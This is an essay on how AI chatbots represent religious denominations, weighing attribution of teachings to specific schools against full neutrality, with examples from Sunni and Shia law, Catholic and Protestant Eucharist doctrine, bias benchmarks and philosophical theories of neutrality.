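A believer might reply that "Islam teaches" often means "true Islam teaches", so a Sunni preacher who uses the phrase this way isn't misreporting anyone. A chatbot could mean this only if its developer had decided which Islam is true. Christian Today quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that such roles "belong to individuals, religious leaders, and congregations".

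A model can avoid the error by attributing the rule to a school or by writing "most Muslims". It doesn't have to list every school or give each the same number of words.

A model can split its answers evenly between a religion's branches and still misreport the religion. Maheshwari and colleagues credit Mistral-Nemo-12B with "near-perfect neutrality" because its English answers split almost equally. But if a chatbot alternated between branches and presented each answer as Islam's, it would misreport Islam on every question.

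Alternating among the Sunni schools could even make a user's prayer invalid. Hanafis hold that flowing blood breaks the ritual purity needed for prayer and that touching one's wife does not. Shafi'is hold the opposite on both points. If a man has bled and touched his wife, and a model gives him the Shafi'i rule on blood and the Hanafi rule on touch, he will pray in a state that neither school accepts. Jurists call such mixing *talfiq*, and many forbid it. The equal split that Abdelaal and colleagues use to detect a preference would therefore be a poor target for real answers. They also told models to select "the correct answer" and reply with one letter, so no answer could name the school it followed.

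### Equal respect

A second argument for treating denominations evenly starts from most people's belief that bias between religions is wrong. Paul Martens, an ethicist at Baylor University, gave a religious version of this belief in the university's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). He said that Baylor wants AI to get Baylor's own faith right and, "as an expression of the golden rule", expects the same accuracy and fairness for other faiths.

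Supporters of even treatment argue that bias between religions is wrong because creed matters to people and shapes how they marry, raise children and bury their dead. Denominations shape these things too. A divorced Catholic generally needs an annulment to remarry in church, while most Protestant churches don't require one. They conclude that bias between denominations is wrong for the same reason. Laws that protect creed usually cover denominations as well.

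Denomination does not matter to everyone. In a Pew Research Center survey of Muslims in 39 countries, published in 2012, many described themselves as "just a Muslim", including more than half of those in Indonesia. This weakens the argument only partly, because Muslims who do identify as Sunni or Shia still have the same claim to respect, and those who are "just a Muslim" have not asked for one school's rules to be presented as Islam's.

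Hostility toward a religious group makes bias against it worse, but bias can be unfair without hostility. A chatbot that drafted sermons for Methodists but refused to draft them for Baptists would treat Baptists unfairly even where nobody persecutes them, and only the importance of creed explains why. This example answers the objection that bias against Muslims or Jews is wrong because of the hostility they face, and not because creed is important. On that view, Shia in Pakistan would have a strong claim to even treatment and Methodists in England hardly any.

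Equal respect can reasonably require neutrality of treatment, which means applying the same rules and standards to every denomination, whatever results follow. This takes much more than attributing each view to the group that holds it. For example, a model could write that Sunnis consider Abu Bakr the rightful successor to Muhammad because the community chose him, and that Shia believe the leadership belonged to Ali. Both claims are accurate and attributed, but the model gives a reason only for the Sunni view. Shia support theirs by citing a speech at Ghadir Khumm in which Muhammad said that Ali was the *mawla* of everyone whose *mawla* he himself was. Sunni collections also record the saying, and the dispute is largely about whether *mawla* there means "master" or "friend". A model that regularly gives one side's reasons and only the other side's conclusions treats them unequally, even if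 every sentence is true.

### Losing the standing to describe one's own religion

Minorities within a religion may also lose their say in what the religion is. Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) is the standard account of how people can be wronged as knowers. In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against the speaker's group. One of Fricker's main examples is the jury in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, which disbelieves an innocent Black defendant. In hermeneutical injustice, a group has had so little part in forming society's shared concepts that its members struggle to understand their experience or explain it to others. For example, women had no accepted name for sexual harassment until American campaigners coined the term in the 1970s.

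Suppose a Shia student tells a classmate that Muslims can pray with their arms at their sides. The classmate asks a chatbot, which replies that Islam requires folded hands, so the classmate concludes that the student is mistaken about her own religion. The student has lost credibility she deserved. This isn't quite what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, because the classmate made an innocent error and Fricker's concept requires prejudice.

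Hermeneutical injustice doesn't require a prejudiced individual, but it doesn't fit perfectly either, because Shia Muslims already have centuries of law and theology in which to explain themselves. Outsiders don't use that tradition. In a 2012 paper, Gaile Pohlhaus described this kind of situation, where a marginalised group has the concepts it needs but dominant groups refuse to learn them. A language model can reproduce the neglect in its training text without refusing anything itself. Jackie Kay, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Shakir Mohamed argue similarly in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) that models can amplify existing injustices by repeating dominant viewpoints.

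If this is the problem, attributing a claim to a particular group does not always fix it. "Shia reject the Sunnah" attributes to Shia Muslims a position that Ja'fari jurists do not hold. Informed members of the group must be able to recognise the description as theirs.

CEFE-AI is trying to collect such descriptions. In its slides, it asks audiences what AI gets wrong about their faith and invites them to help write questions on that faith's history and doctrine. Coverage so far is uneven. The slides' chart of accuracy over time uses 1,300 questions on Latter-day Saint history and doctrine, and all four member universities are Christian or Jewish. Gong says the consortium is working to include universities in the Middle East, India and East Asia.

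Abdelaal and colleagues' benchmark has a similar gap. They present it as a test of Islamic knowledge, but all 4,000 of its questions on hadith (reports of what Muhammad said and did) draw on six collections that Sunnis accept as canonical, while Shia use others. The researchers acknowledge this limit, but a developer who trained a model to score well on the test would still be teaching it to treat Sunni hadith as the hadith of all Muslims.

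### Scale

A widely used model that leans towards one denomination could sway more people than any preacher. Billy Graham's organisation estimates that the evangelist preached to nearly 215 million people at his events over about six decades. ChatGPT receives that many requests about religion in just over three weeks. One person can send many requests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but no preacher has ever answered questions on this scale. Because all the model's users would encounter the same leaning, the religion could also become more uniform.

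The argument assumes that many people encounter the same leaning. Tests have found that models lean in different directions, which would dilute the effect if people used them equally. But Israelsen and colleagues cite 2025 figures that put OpenAI's GPT models at about 77% of the chatbot market, so a default in one company's products could reach most users.

The view also assumes that chatbots' answers change users' minds. Gong cites a 2025 experiment by Jing Zhang and colleagues, in which people who read AI-written descriptions of Christianity and Judaism rated those religions more highly than people who read conventional descriptions. For Islam, the AI text lowered the rating. Israelsen and colleagues found that 17 of the 28 replies their human raters scored appealed to authority, a known persuasion technique, though one author classified them by hand. There is no evidence yet that a chatbot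 has changed how anyone prays, and Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how large the effect on users is or whether it lasts.

Print has helped to make a religion more uniform before. Muslims recite the Quran in several accepted readings, with small differences in wording and pronunciation. In 1924 the Egyptian authorities published an edition in the Hafs reading, which was already widespread. Mass printing helped make it the standard in most of the Muslim world, although the Warsh reading remains common in North and West Africa. Some believers would welcome more uniformity, since many Christians and Muslims regard division as a failing. But they usually hope to reach unity by persuasion rather than through a default that nobody chose.

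Graham's audiences also knew that he was a Baptist and could discount what he told them accordingly, but a chatbot user who reads "Islam says" can't tell which denomination's teaching follows. Attributing each teaching to the denomination that holds it gives the user that information, which addresses much of the worry about scale. The remaining worry is the influence of whichever teaching a model names first, which grows with the number of people who have no firm view of their own.

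### Where sectarian conflict is live

In November 2024, gunmen attacked a convoy in Kurram, a district of north-west Pakistan with a long history of Sunni–Shia violence, and killed more than 40 people, most of them Shia. A model's answer that calls a minority deviant or un-Islamic could encourage attacks on that minority there. Some people consider this risk reason enough to insist that models treat denominations evenly.

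There is little evidence of such an effect. The tests of Sunni and Shia answers did not measure how readers reacted. The nearest precedent is Facebook's role in Myanmar. In 2018, UN investigators called the platform a "useful instrument" for people spreading hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. But people on Facebook wrote posts and shared them with one another, whereas a chatbot answers users one at a time. The case for caution depends more on how bad the harm would be than on how likely it is.

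Treating denominations evenly may also be the wrong way to prevent harm. The sentence "Some Sunnis regard Shia as unbelievers, and Shia reject the charge" is accurate, attributed and balanced, but it presents as one side of a debate an accusation that people have used to justify murder. A threatened minority needs a model to protect it, which can mean giving less room to the people who condemn it. It may also mean not asking which branch a user follows, or not storing the answer. Adapting answers to the user's country doesn't protect minorities, because it gives everyone the teaching of the local majority.

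Abdelaal and colleagues warn that people could misuse their results on bias to claim that models favour particular sects, and ask that nobody use the results for "inflammatory claims" about companies or religious communities.

### Does it matter that people choose their religion?

One argument against comparing denominational bias with racial bias is that people can leave their church but not their race, so those who dislike how a model treats their church are free to join another.

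The objection draws on the idea that egalitarians should aim to remove disadvantages for which people are not responsible, which the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989). For expensive tastes, he asked whether a person could have avoided developing the taste or could now get rid of it. Many religious beliefs would count as unchosen under that test. A Catholic can't simply decide to find the pope's authority false, and most people first learn their religion from their parents. Israelsen and colleagues cite a Pew figure that about 35% of American adults have left the religious affiliation of their childhood. Such change is common, but most people keep their childhood affiliation, and a change of belief needn't be a choice.

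Peter Jones's *Bearing the Consequences of Belief* (1994) offers a better version of the objection, because it doesn't depend on choice. Jones accepts that people don't choose beliefs as they choose goods in a shop, but argues that they should normally bear the consequences of their beliefs anyway. Believers don't see their faith as a handicap. A Muslim who goes hungry during Ramadan would find it odd, or insulting, to be offered compensation for the misfortune of being Muslim.

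Shia Muslims accept fasting and prayer as burdens of their faith, but being misdescribed isn't one of those burdens, because nothing in Shia belief requires them to accept a chatbot's claim that Islam requires the Sunni prayer posture. Jones's reasoning has more force against larger demands, such as a tiny church's insistence that AI companies hire specialists to study its doctrine. It doesn't affect the argument from error, since a chatbot should get the rules of chess right even though people choose to play.

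### Is an answer something to share out?

Another objection is that fairness concerns the division of scarce goods, and answers aren't scarce, since giving a Hanafi a correct answer doesn't stop a Maliki from getting one.

That is true, but useful help is still a good that people can receive in unequal amounts. In the test by Atif and colleagues, GPT-4o answered English questions about Maliki law less accurately than those about Hanafi law, so a Maliki gets less than a Hanafi for the same subscription. Some things in an answer are also scarce, because only one teaching can come first and only one can be the default when the model gives a single ruling.

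In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Elizabeth Anderson argues that equality is mainly about how people stand in relation to one another, and that the division of goods matters largely because it affects those relations. On this view, if a chatbot treats Sunni teaching as Islam and Shia teaching as a variant, the two groups do not stand as equals, even if every user gets a useful answer.

The objection does rule out closing the gap in GPT-4o's accuracy by making its Hanafi answers worse, which would help nobody. The aim should be to improve the poor answers, and equal scores matter only as a sign that those answers have improved.

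The arguments for treating denominations evenly don't require giving small groups as much space as large ones. Ibadi Muslims, who live mainly in Oman, are perhaps 1% of Muslims or fewer, and an introduction to Islam that gave them as many pages as Sunnis would mislead its readers. The arguments concern whether what is said about a group is accurate and free of slights, and a single sentence about Ibadis can be both.

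### Attribution or full neutrality

A chatbot that attributes every ruling correctly can still breach equal respect by explaining only one branch's reasoning. For example, it might always give the Sunni ruling first, with its reasoning, and then state the Shia ruling in a single sentence. This chatbot makes no error about what Muslims teach, and users can tell whose teaching they are reading, which answers most of the worry about scale. It doesn't misrepresent Shia Muslims either, if Shia readers recognise the ruling as theirs.

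Equal respect is therefore the only one of the five arguments that requires full neutrality of treatment. A model that attributes views to a group accurately, and in terms the group would accept, satisfies the argument from error and mostly satisfies the arguments from erasure and scale. The danger to minorities can call for unequal treatment that favours whichever group is under threat. None of the five requires neutrality of effect, where the model's answers leave every denomination equally well off.

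The case for attribution is therefore much stronger than the case for full neutrality. Attribution only requires a model to report correctly who teaches what, and even someone who thinks only one denomination is right can accept that.

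## The view that neutrality is itself a religious position

Some philosophers and scholars of religion argue that every supposedly neutral stance rests on commitments that some believers reject. They therefore doubt an assumption behind the case for attribution, that someone who believes in one true church can accept an answer that reports who teaches what. On this view, a chatbot that lists denominations side by side takes a position on their dispute by treating them as alternatives.

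### Four senses of neutrality

Philosophers worked out what neutrality means by asking how a state should treat citizens who disagree about what makes a life good. John Rawls took up the question in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), partly to answer the charge that his theory of justice was biased towards individualism. He distinguished neutrality of aim, which means that a state doesn't set out to favour any one way of life, from neutrality of effect, which means that its policies leave every way of life equally successful. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because any set of institutions influences which beliefs attract followers. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), a paper on responsible AI, cites his view that trying to counteract this influence is "futile".

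*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) quotes Charles Larmore's definition of neutral principles as those that people can justify without appealing to their own controversial views of the good life. By this definition, a law that closes shops on Sundays is neutral if its supporters defend it as a way to give people a shared day of rest, but not if they defend it as God's commandment.

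Joseph Raz, a critic of neutrality, defined it as helping or hindering the parties to a conflict equally. He argued that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline used to judge it. Suppose Uruguay could sell a useful commodity to both sides in a war between Somalia and Ethiopia, but only one of them is short of it. If Uruguay sells nothing, it hinders the side with the shortage more. If it starts selling, most people would say it has given up its neutrality. A chatbot's developer faces a similar problem. If most websites already explain Sunni prayer, giving Sunni and Shia prayer equal space may leave Shia users worse informed overall, but giving Shia prayer more space could look like favouritism.

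Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), proposed a fourth sense, neutrality of treatment, which requires a state's policies to accommodate rival ways of life equally. He gave the example of legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority church's teaching is true, but establish that church because they expect citizens to respect the state more if it has one. Their aim and justification are neutral, yet they have favoured one religion. Neutrality of effect would rule out this policy, but it would also rule out nearly every other. Patten therefore looked at what a state gives each group rather than at its motives or the results.

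A company that presents Sunni practice as the practice of Islam as a whole because most Muslims are Sunni is in much the same position as those legislators. The table compares that default with an answer that attributes each prayer posture to its school.

| Sense of neutrality | What it requires | Sunni posture given as Islam's | Each posture attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Not trying to make one denomination more successful | Neutral | Neutral |
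| Justification | Not relying on a judgement that one denomination's teaching is better | Neutral | Neutral |
| Treatment | Accommodating each denomination equally | Not neutral | Neutral, if the answer explains each equally well |
| Effect | Leaving every denomination equally successful | Not neutral | Probably not neutral |

Critics of neutrality would dispute the third entry in the last column because they think treating denominations as alternatives already suits some of them better than others.

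### Critics of secular neutrality

The literary theorist and legal scholar Stanley Fish holds that neutral principles do not exist. As The Christian Century summarised his view, there are no standards "not already inflected with substantive commitments" about what the world is like. In *Stanley Fish replies to Richard John Neuhaus*, he argues that believers reason as nonbelievers do, but from a first premise that nonbelievers deny. On this view, settling a religious question "by reason alone" favours whoever's premise the parties start from.

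Fish applied this to a public law school in California that asked every club to admit all students. The school withheld official recognition from a Christian student group because the group required its members to share its beliefs. A chess club can admit everyone without giving anything up, but Fish wrote that religious groups must choose between "altering their core beliefs or forfeiting privileges enjoyed by others", in a passage quoted in First Things' *cutting religion down to liberal size* (2010).

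The anthropologist Talal Asad argued in *Genealogies of Religion* (1993) that scholars who define religion mainly as a set of beliefs are generalising from modern Christianity, in which faith became a private matter separate from law and politics. Discipline and practice were at least as central as belief for medieval monks and for many Muslims.

Saba Mahmood's *Religious Difference in a Secular Age* (2015) argues that secular government in Egypt reshaped religious differences and often sharpened them. The modern state left family law to religious communities. Under a 1955 law meant to respect denominations, for example, Egyptian courts apply a church's own family law only when both spouses belong to the same denomination, and otherwise apply rules derived from Islamic law. Some Coptic Orthodox Christians whose church would not grant them a divorce have therefore joined another church to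 obtain one.

Winnifred Sullivan's *The Impossibility of Religious Freedom* (2005) concerns a Florida city cemetery that allowed only flat grave markers. Families had put up crosses, statues and Stars of David, and Sullivan testified for them as an expert. The judge decided that these displays were personal preferences, not required by the families' religions. Sullivan concluded that a court cannot protect religion without deciding what counts as religion, and that such decisions tend to favour official doctrine over what ordinary believers do.

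Chatbots can make similar assumptions. One that asks a Muslim "Which school do you follow?" assumes the user has one, although many Muslims describe themselves as "just a Muslim". The prompts in the conversion study describe a user who feels drawn from one group to another, so they treat religion as a personal decision. That suits evangelical Christianity better than Orthodox Judaism, which regards anyone born to a Jewish mother as Jewish whatever they later believe.

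These critics' argument about hidden premises still applies to chatbots, but they wrote mostly about institutions with power over people. A court can order a family to remove a cross from a grave, and a law school can withhold a club's funding. A chatbot that describes a church badly does less damage, and the user can ignore it.

### One true church or many branches

Some churches regard one another as valid branches of a single Church. In the Leuenberg Agreement of 1973, Lutheran and Reformed churches in Europe agreed to share pulpits and Communion despite remaining differences. A chatbot that describes Lutheran and Reformed Christianity as two valid traditions is more or less repeating what these churches teach about each other.

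The same sentence about Catholics and Baptists contradicts Catholic teaching. The Vatican's *Dominus Iesus* (2000) teaches that the one Church of Christ "subsists in" the Catholic Church. It recognises Eastern churches with valid bishops and a valid Eucharist as "true particular Churches". Communities without these, including most Protestant ones, are "not Churches in the proper sense", although their baptised members are in imperfect communion with the Catholic Church. Catholics may not think of the Church of Christ as "nothing more than a collection" of such bodies. A list that puts Catholics, Orthodox Christians and Baptists on the same level therefore leaves out two distinctions that matter to Catholics, one between the Catholic Church and other churches and one between churches and other Christian communities.

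Even the choice of words can imply a religious position. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Declares Catholicism Sole Path to Salvation*, the Vatican ordered bishops to avoid the phrase "sister churches" on the grounds that the one Church is the "mother" of all particular churches. English-speaking Protestants made the word "denomination" common, and many of them understood their churches as differently named parts of one Church. Some Catholics and Orthodox Christians object to the word for that reason.

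The evangelical magazine Christianity Today rejected the Vatican's ranking, writing "Naturally, we disagree," but its editors valued documents like *Dominus Iesus* for spelling out what each side believes. They pointed out that Catholics and evangelicals both recite a creed about "one holy catholic and apostolic Church" but mean different things by those words. They thought clear disagreement was a better basis for cooperation than shared words with different meanings.

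### Three readers of an answer about the Eucharist

Suppose a chatbot explains the Eucharist, the Christian rite of bread and wine. It says that Catholics believe the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, Lutherans believe his body and blood are truly present with the bread and wine, and Baptists see the rite as a memorial of his death. It then says that all three are equally valid ways to understand what Jesus did at the Last Supper.

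A Catholic who knows the decrees of the Council of Trent will reject the final sentence. In 1551 the council condemned anyone who says that Christ is present in the Eucharist only as in a sign, which is roughly the Baptist view. It also condemned anyone who says that the substance of bread and wine remains alongside his body and blood, which is roughly the Lutheran view.

Lutherans will reject it too. In the Augsburg Confession of 1530, they declared that Christ's body and blood are truly present in the Lord's Supper and disapproved of those who teach otherwise. Luther also dismissed the Catholic account of how the bread changes as sophistry.

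The *Baptist Faith and Message*, the Southern Baptists' current statement of faith, calls the Lord's Supper a "symbolic act of obedience". English Baptists went further in their 1689 confession, calling the Catholic doctrine of transubstantiation contrary to Scripture and common sense, and a cause of "gross idolatries".

The final sentence therefore expresses a fourth position, that the differences do not matter much. Many Christians hold this position, but none of the three groups officially teaches it. Without that sentence, the answer contains only three attributed claims, and all three readers can agree that it reports their teachings correctly.

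They might still object to some of the wording. Baptists usually say "the Lord's Supper" and call it an ordinance, not a sacrament. The word "memorial" also leaves out the 1689 confession's teaching that believers feed spiritually on Christ in the rite. A better-informed answer could fix both problems.

Staying neutral is harder when a chatbot gives advice. If a Baptist guest at a Catholic wedding asks whether to take Communion, "that's a personal decision" sounds neutral but matches the practice of churches that invite everyone to take it, such as the United Methodist Church. The Catholic Church normally gives Communion only to Catholics, and the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod also restricts it. The chatbot would be siding with the Methodists on a matter for the host church to decide. It could instead explain the Catholic rule and suggest that the guest ask the priest about exceptions.

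### Three readers of an answer about the four schools

A chatbot might tell a Muslim that there are four equally valid schools of law, the Hanafi, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali, and that Muslims may follow any of them. Most Sunni scholars would accept something close to this.

A traditional Hanafi would still qualify "equally". Hanafi jurists repeat a maxim, found in al-Haskafi's seventeenth-century manual *al-Durr al-mukhtar*, that their own school is right but may be wrong, while an opposing school is wrong but may be right. They accept a Maliki's prayer as valid without thinking the Maliki rule is as likely to be correct. Many would also object if "any of them" led people to choose the easiest rule each time.

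Salafis, who want to return to the practice of the earliest Muslims, would object more strongly. Some Salafi scholars belong to the Hanbali school, but others oppose loyalty to any school. One of the most influential of these was the hadith scholar Muhammad Nasir al-Din al-Albani. In *The Prophet's Prayer Described*, he quotes the founders of the four schools telling followers to abandon their opinions if a sound hadith contradicts them. He also rejects as baseless a popular saying that disagreement among Muslims is a mercy. Al-Albani concluded that the Prophet placed his hands on his chest in prayer and that reports of other positions are weak. For him, a list of the schools' different postures would be mostly mistakes.

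A Shia Muslim will first notice that the Ja'fari school is missing, but adding it as a fifth option would not satisfy every Shia. Muhammad Rida al-Muzaffar, an Iraqi scholar whose summary of Shia belief is widely used in teaching, held that Muslims must take religious rulings from the Imams (Ali and a line of his descendants) and that following anyone else does not fulfil their duty. So the claim that all five schools are valid contradicts his teaching as well as al-Albani's.

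In 1959 Mahmud Shaltut, a leading Sunni and the head of Al-Azhar in Cairo, ruled that Muslims may worship according to the Ja'fari school, just as they may follow the Sunni schools. A chatbot that calls all five schools equally valid is expressing a view close to Shaltut's and contrary to those of al-Albani and al-Muzaffar. This is the strongest evidence for the objection, because it shows that pluralism has supporters and opponents within Islam and is not a view from outside.

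The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes respect for people as reasoners from respect for their doctrines. The first means taking seriously people's ability to examine and revise their beliefs, and the second means not denigrating the beliefs they have reached. Neither requires anyone to call those doctrines equally valid, though developers might think otherwise. Al-Albani would probably not have felt respected by a chatbot that put his conclusion on a par with ones he considered baseless.

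### Whether the default is secular

A related charge is that models start from a secular view of life and treat religion as an optional extra. The main evidence is *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, which CEFE-AI released in May 2026. The study asked 27 models 150 questions about everyday ethical and personal matters, such as how to save a marriage after infidelity, without mentioning religion. On average, only 8.4% of the models' answers referred to religion, counting even a suggestion to pray or see a priest.

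The researchers also surveyed 1,125 American adults. Each rated ten questions from 1 to 5 on whether they would expect an answer to mention religion. In every category of question, people expected religion to come up more often than models mentioned it.

The gap is this large partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. They began with 343 and kept the 150 on which models' behaviour and people's expectations differed most. Many of the 343 came from real chat logs, and a language model had already filtered these to keep only questions where a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion. The 8.4% figure therefore doesn't show how often models mention religion in everyday advice.

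The full set of 343 gives a fairer picture. People's average rating was about 3, which meant "maybe", and models generally did not mention religion. People's ratings correlated only weakly with models' mentions (0.257), accounting for about 7% of the variation. This suggests that models' mentions of religion are not concentrated where people most expect them.

Even that comparison is loose, as the researchers acknowledge, because the survey measured expectations and the test measured behaviour. Respondents also had to imagine a conversation between "two ordinary people", and someone might expect a friend to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so.

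Some of the scoring is doubtful. One printed answer recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", yet it received a zero. The paper also contradicts itself about grief, which the results section puts among the topics where models mentioned religion most and the discussion section puts among those where they mentioned it least. Its main claim, that models neglect religion most in practical matters, is therefore uncertain.

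They write that "secularism is not necessarily neutrality", though they do not accuse the models of anti-religious bias. They are right about secularism, since advice to see a therapist rather than a priest reflects a view about where help comes from. But the conversion study counts against a simple secular bias. *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026) reports that models generally treated joining atheism or agnosticism less favourably than leaving them. Models seem to leave religion out unless someone raises it, but they do not seem to favour unbelief when the subject comes up.

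A secular default may also affect denominations unequally, though nobody has measured this. In one test question, a person who had made many mistakes in the past year asked what to do. GPT-5.4's advice was to apologise and make a plan. A Baptist might add a private prayer to that, but a Catholic who has sinned gravely must confess to a priest, so the advice leaves out a required step.

Mentioning religion more often would create a denominational problem. When GPT-5.4 answered "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years, the researchers criticised it for not mentioning creation narratives. The Catholic Church does not dispute that figure, and Georges Lemaître, the physicist who first proposed what became the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest. Some evangelical churches teach that the universe is only thousands of years old. A chatbot that presented their view as the religious one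 would treat a religion as having a single position, as the phrase "Islam says" does.

### Unequal effects and unequal treatment

Defenders of neutrality can reply that an answer may suit one church better than another and still treat both the same way. Patten gives the example of a town that opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball and only a handful want to play cricket, so softball players benefit far more. But the town has given both groups the same right to use the field, and the cricketers benefit less because they can't find enough players.

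An attributed answer could also affect denominations unequally, even if the chatbot follows the same rule for each. If it reports Catholic and Baptist teaching equally well, a Catholic may worry that readers will come to see the Church as one option among many, and Baptists would have less to lose from that.

This reply fails if the rule presupposes one side's view. A rule to describe every denomination as valid, on the grounds that all are valid, applies to everyone, but only some people accept its premise. A Catholic, a Baptist and an atheist can all follow a rule to report what each body teaches, because it does not presuppose any side's view. Catholic encyclopedias, for example, have long described Protestant doctrines without endorsing them.

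Patten also describes evenhandedness, in which a town that builds a skateboard park for some residents builds comparable facilities for others. A chatbot would do something similar by drafting a homily for a Catholic priest that affirms that the bread changes, and a sermon for a Baptist pastor that denies it. Neither text has to present its church as one option among many. Principled pluralism, the proposal that models answer from within a tradition, develops this idea.

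DeVries (2020) criticizes evenhandedness, arguing that states fail to respect citizens' moral equality when they try to spread advantages evenly across ways of life. This is a reason not to measure fairness by whether each church gets the same number of words, but it is not an objection to describing each church accurately.

### Degrees of neutrality

Even if perfect neutrality is impossible, it doesn't follow that all answers are equally partisan, though critics often make that inference. "Islam requires folded hands" is more partisan than "most Sunnis fold their hands, and most Shia don't", even if the second answer still names Sunnis first. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) similarly argues that developers can approximate political neutrality without achieving it.

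Raz's view is disputed. *Embracing Contradiction* quotes him as writing that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reads him as denying that a state can even approximate it.

Iwasa supports the stricter view with a numerical example. Suppose two citizens want different amounts of some good, −4 and 6. A state can be neutral by supplying 1, which is 5 units from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, the state now favours that person, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could be nearly neutral by supplying 1,000, since the distances would be 1,004, 994 and 999, but that is far from what any of them wants.

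The example fits a chatbot that declines every religious question, which treats everyone almost equally because it helps none of them. It doesn't fit attribution well, because a chatbot that reports three teachings does not have to pick a single point between them. Iwasa's problem returns only when an answer must recommend one action, as with the wedding guest.

### Reporting without endorsing

The statement "The Catholic Church teaches that the bread becomes the body of Christ" is true whether or not the doctrine is true, so a Baptist can accept the statement while rejecting the doctrine. Attributing a view to a church therefore asserts less than endorsing that view. It also asserts less than saying that all the views are valid, which is a favorable judgment about each of them.

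People who think their own denomination is right often prefer answers that say who holds each view. Raza Merchant, who built the Shia chatbot hyder.ai, found attribution useful even within one branch of Islam. Merchant told Brown that where rulings differ, the chatbot aims to say so and point out the relevant scholarly position "rather than presenting one opinion as universally binding".

Fish could answer that the decision to report doctrines instead of teaching the true one already assumes that the question is open. A company does have its own reasons for that decision, such as serving customers of many faiths. But Patten's account allows for this, because he describes neutrality as a "downstream" value, meaning that people can adopt it for reasons that are not themselves neutral. For example, a country that stays out of a war to please an ally is still neutral in it.

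Churches that claim to be the one true Church can have their own reasons to accept attribution. Religion News Service (2000) reported that Cardinal Joseph Ratzinger, when presenting *Dominus Iesus*, criticised relativism but called tolerance, in the sense of respect for freedom of conscience, "a fundamental ethical position" within Christianity. A Catholic can hold that Baptists are wrong about the Eucharist and still want a chatbot to describe the Baptist view correctly.

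### What remains of the objection

The objection is decisive against answers that call denominations equally valid, and against companies that claim their answers favour no denomination in their effects. It has much less force against answers that attribute each teaching to the denomination that holds it. A few believers would reject even these, because they think nobody should repeat a false teaching without refuting it. No answer that serves other denominations could satisfy them, so a company should admit that it has decided against their view instead of calling its answer neutral towards them.

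Fish himself leaves room for workable compromises. In a column quoted in The Immanent Frame's *Stanley Fish on John Milbank’s contribution to “Shari’a in the West”*, he wrote that theory cannot resolve the conflict between secular and religious demands, but that "ad-hoc, opportunistic, local and stop-gap strategies" may keep it at bay. Attribution could be one such strategy, because it needs only enough agreement for a Catholic and a Baptist to recognise their own teachings in the same answer.

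The objection still mostly holds when a user wants to know what to do. A convert who reads an attributed list of prayer postures still has to decide where to put their hands. Advice to "choose whichever feels right" treats this as a matter of individual preference, which al-Albani, al-Muzaffar and most traditional Hanafis would all reject, though they disagree about whom the convert should follow instead. Suggesting that the convert ask their religious community comes closer to what each of them would accept, but it assumes that the convert has joined one.

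## The view that truth and safety come before even treatment

Besides doctrine, denominations make claims that a historian or a doctor can check, and some cause serious hardship for members or people who leave. People who put truth and safety first want a model to say whether those claims are true and to describe the hardship, even if its answer about one denomination is then much less favorable than its answer about another.

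### Where equal answers would be wrong

Some communities do not accept converts. The Druze, whose faith grew out of Ismaili Shia Islam, closed their community to newcomers in the eleventh century. Advice to visit a congregation and ask about joining would be reasonable for a user drawn to Sunni Islam but useless for one drawn to the Druze.

Historical claims also differ in how well the evidence supports them. The Book of Mormon, which Latter-day Saints accept as scripture, describes peoples of Israelite origin in the ancient Americas. Genetic studies trace Native Americans' ancestry overwhelmingly to Asia. The book's introduction called one of these peoples the "principal ancestors" of the American Indians until 2006, when the church changed the wording to "among the ancestors". Large churches have similar problems. For centuries popes cited a document in which the emperor Constantine supposedly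 gave them authority over the western empire, until Lorenzo Valla showed in 1440 that it was a forgery.

Medical claims matter most for safety. In 1998 Seth Asser and Rita Swan reviewed the deaths of 172 American children whose parents had relied on religious healing instead of medicine. Of these children, 140 had conditions that more than 90% of patients survive with treatment. Swan had left Christian Science after her son died and campaigned against legal exemptions for faith healing, but the survival rates come from ordinary medicine.

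Journalists use the term "false balance" for coverage that treats views equally when the evidence for them is unequal. The best-known study of it is Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004), which examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% of the articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it. A reporter can quote both sides accurately in such an article and still mislead readers about what scientists think.

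Attribution doesn't prevent this harm. "Christian Scientists treat diabetes with prayer, and doctors treat it with insulin" attributes each practice correctly, but a parent who reads it as a choice between two traditions could withhold insulin from a diabetic child, who could die without it.

Anthropic tells its model Claude to avoid "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers that dodge controversy. It also forbids Claude from creating false impressions through "selective emphasis". A model can do this by leaving out a church's record of harm, or by bringing up such records only for unpopular churches.

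### Claude's answer about the Jehovah's Witnesses

In the conversion study, a user who had been Jewish all their life felt drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied that the organisation had "serious documented problems with high-control religious group characteristics". Human raters scored this reply 1.2 out of 7 on average. The passages that most influenced the raters, which Israelsen and colleagues print, mix claims that need different kinds of support.

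| Claude's claim | Kind of claim | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The Witnesses wrongly predicted the end of the world for 1914, 1925 and 1975 | Checkable fact | Their publications from before each date |
| Shunning can severely damage families | Checkable fact | Their rules, and research on people who left |
| Former members "consistently" report high psychological costs | Checkable fact | A representative survey of former members |
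| They are a "high-control" group | Disputed characterisation | An agreed definition, which does not exist |
| They would see the user's Jewish background as "essentially worthless" | Disputed characterisation | Partly their teaching on Judaism |
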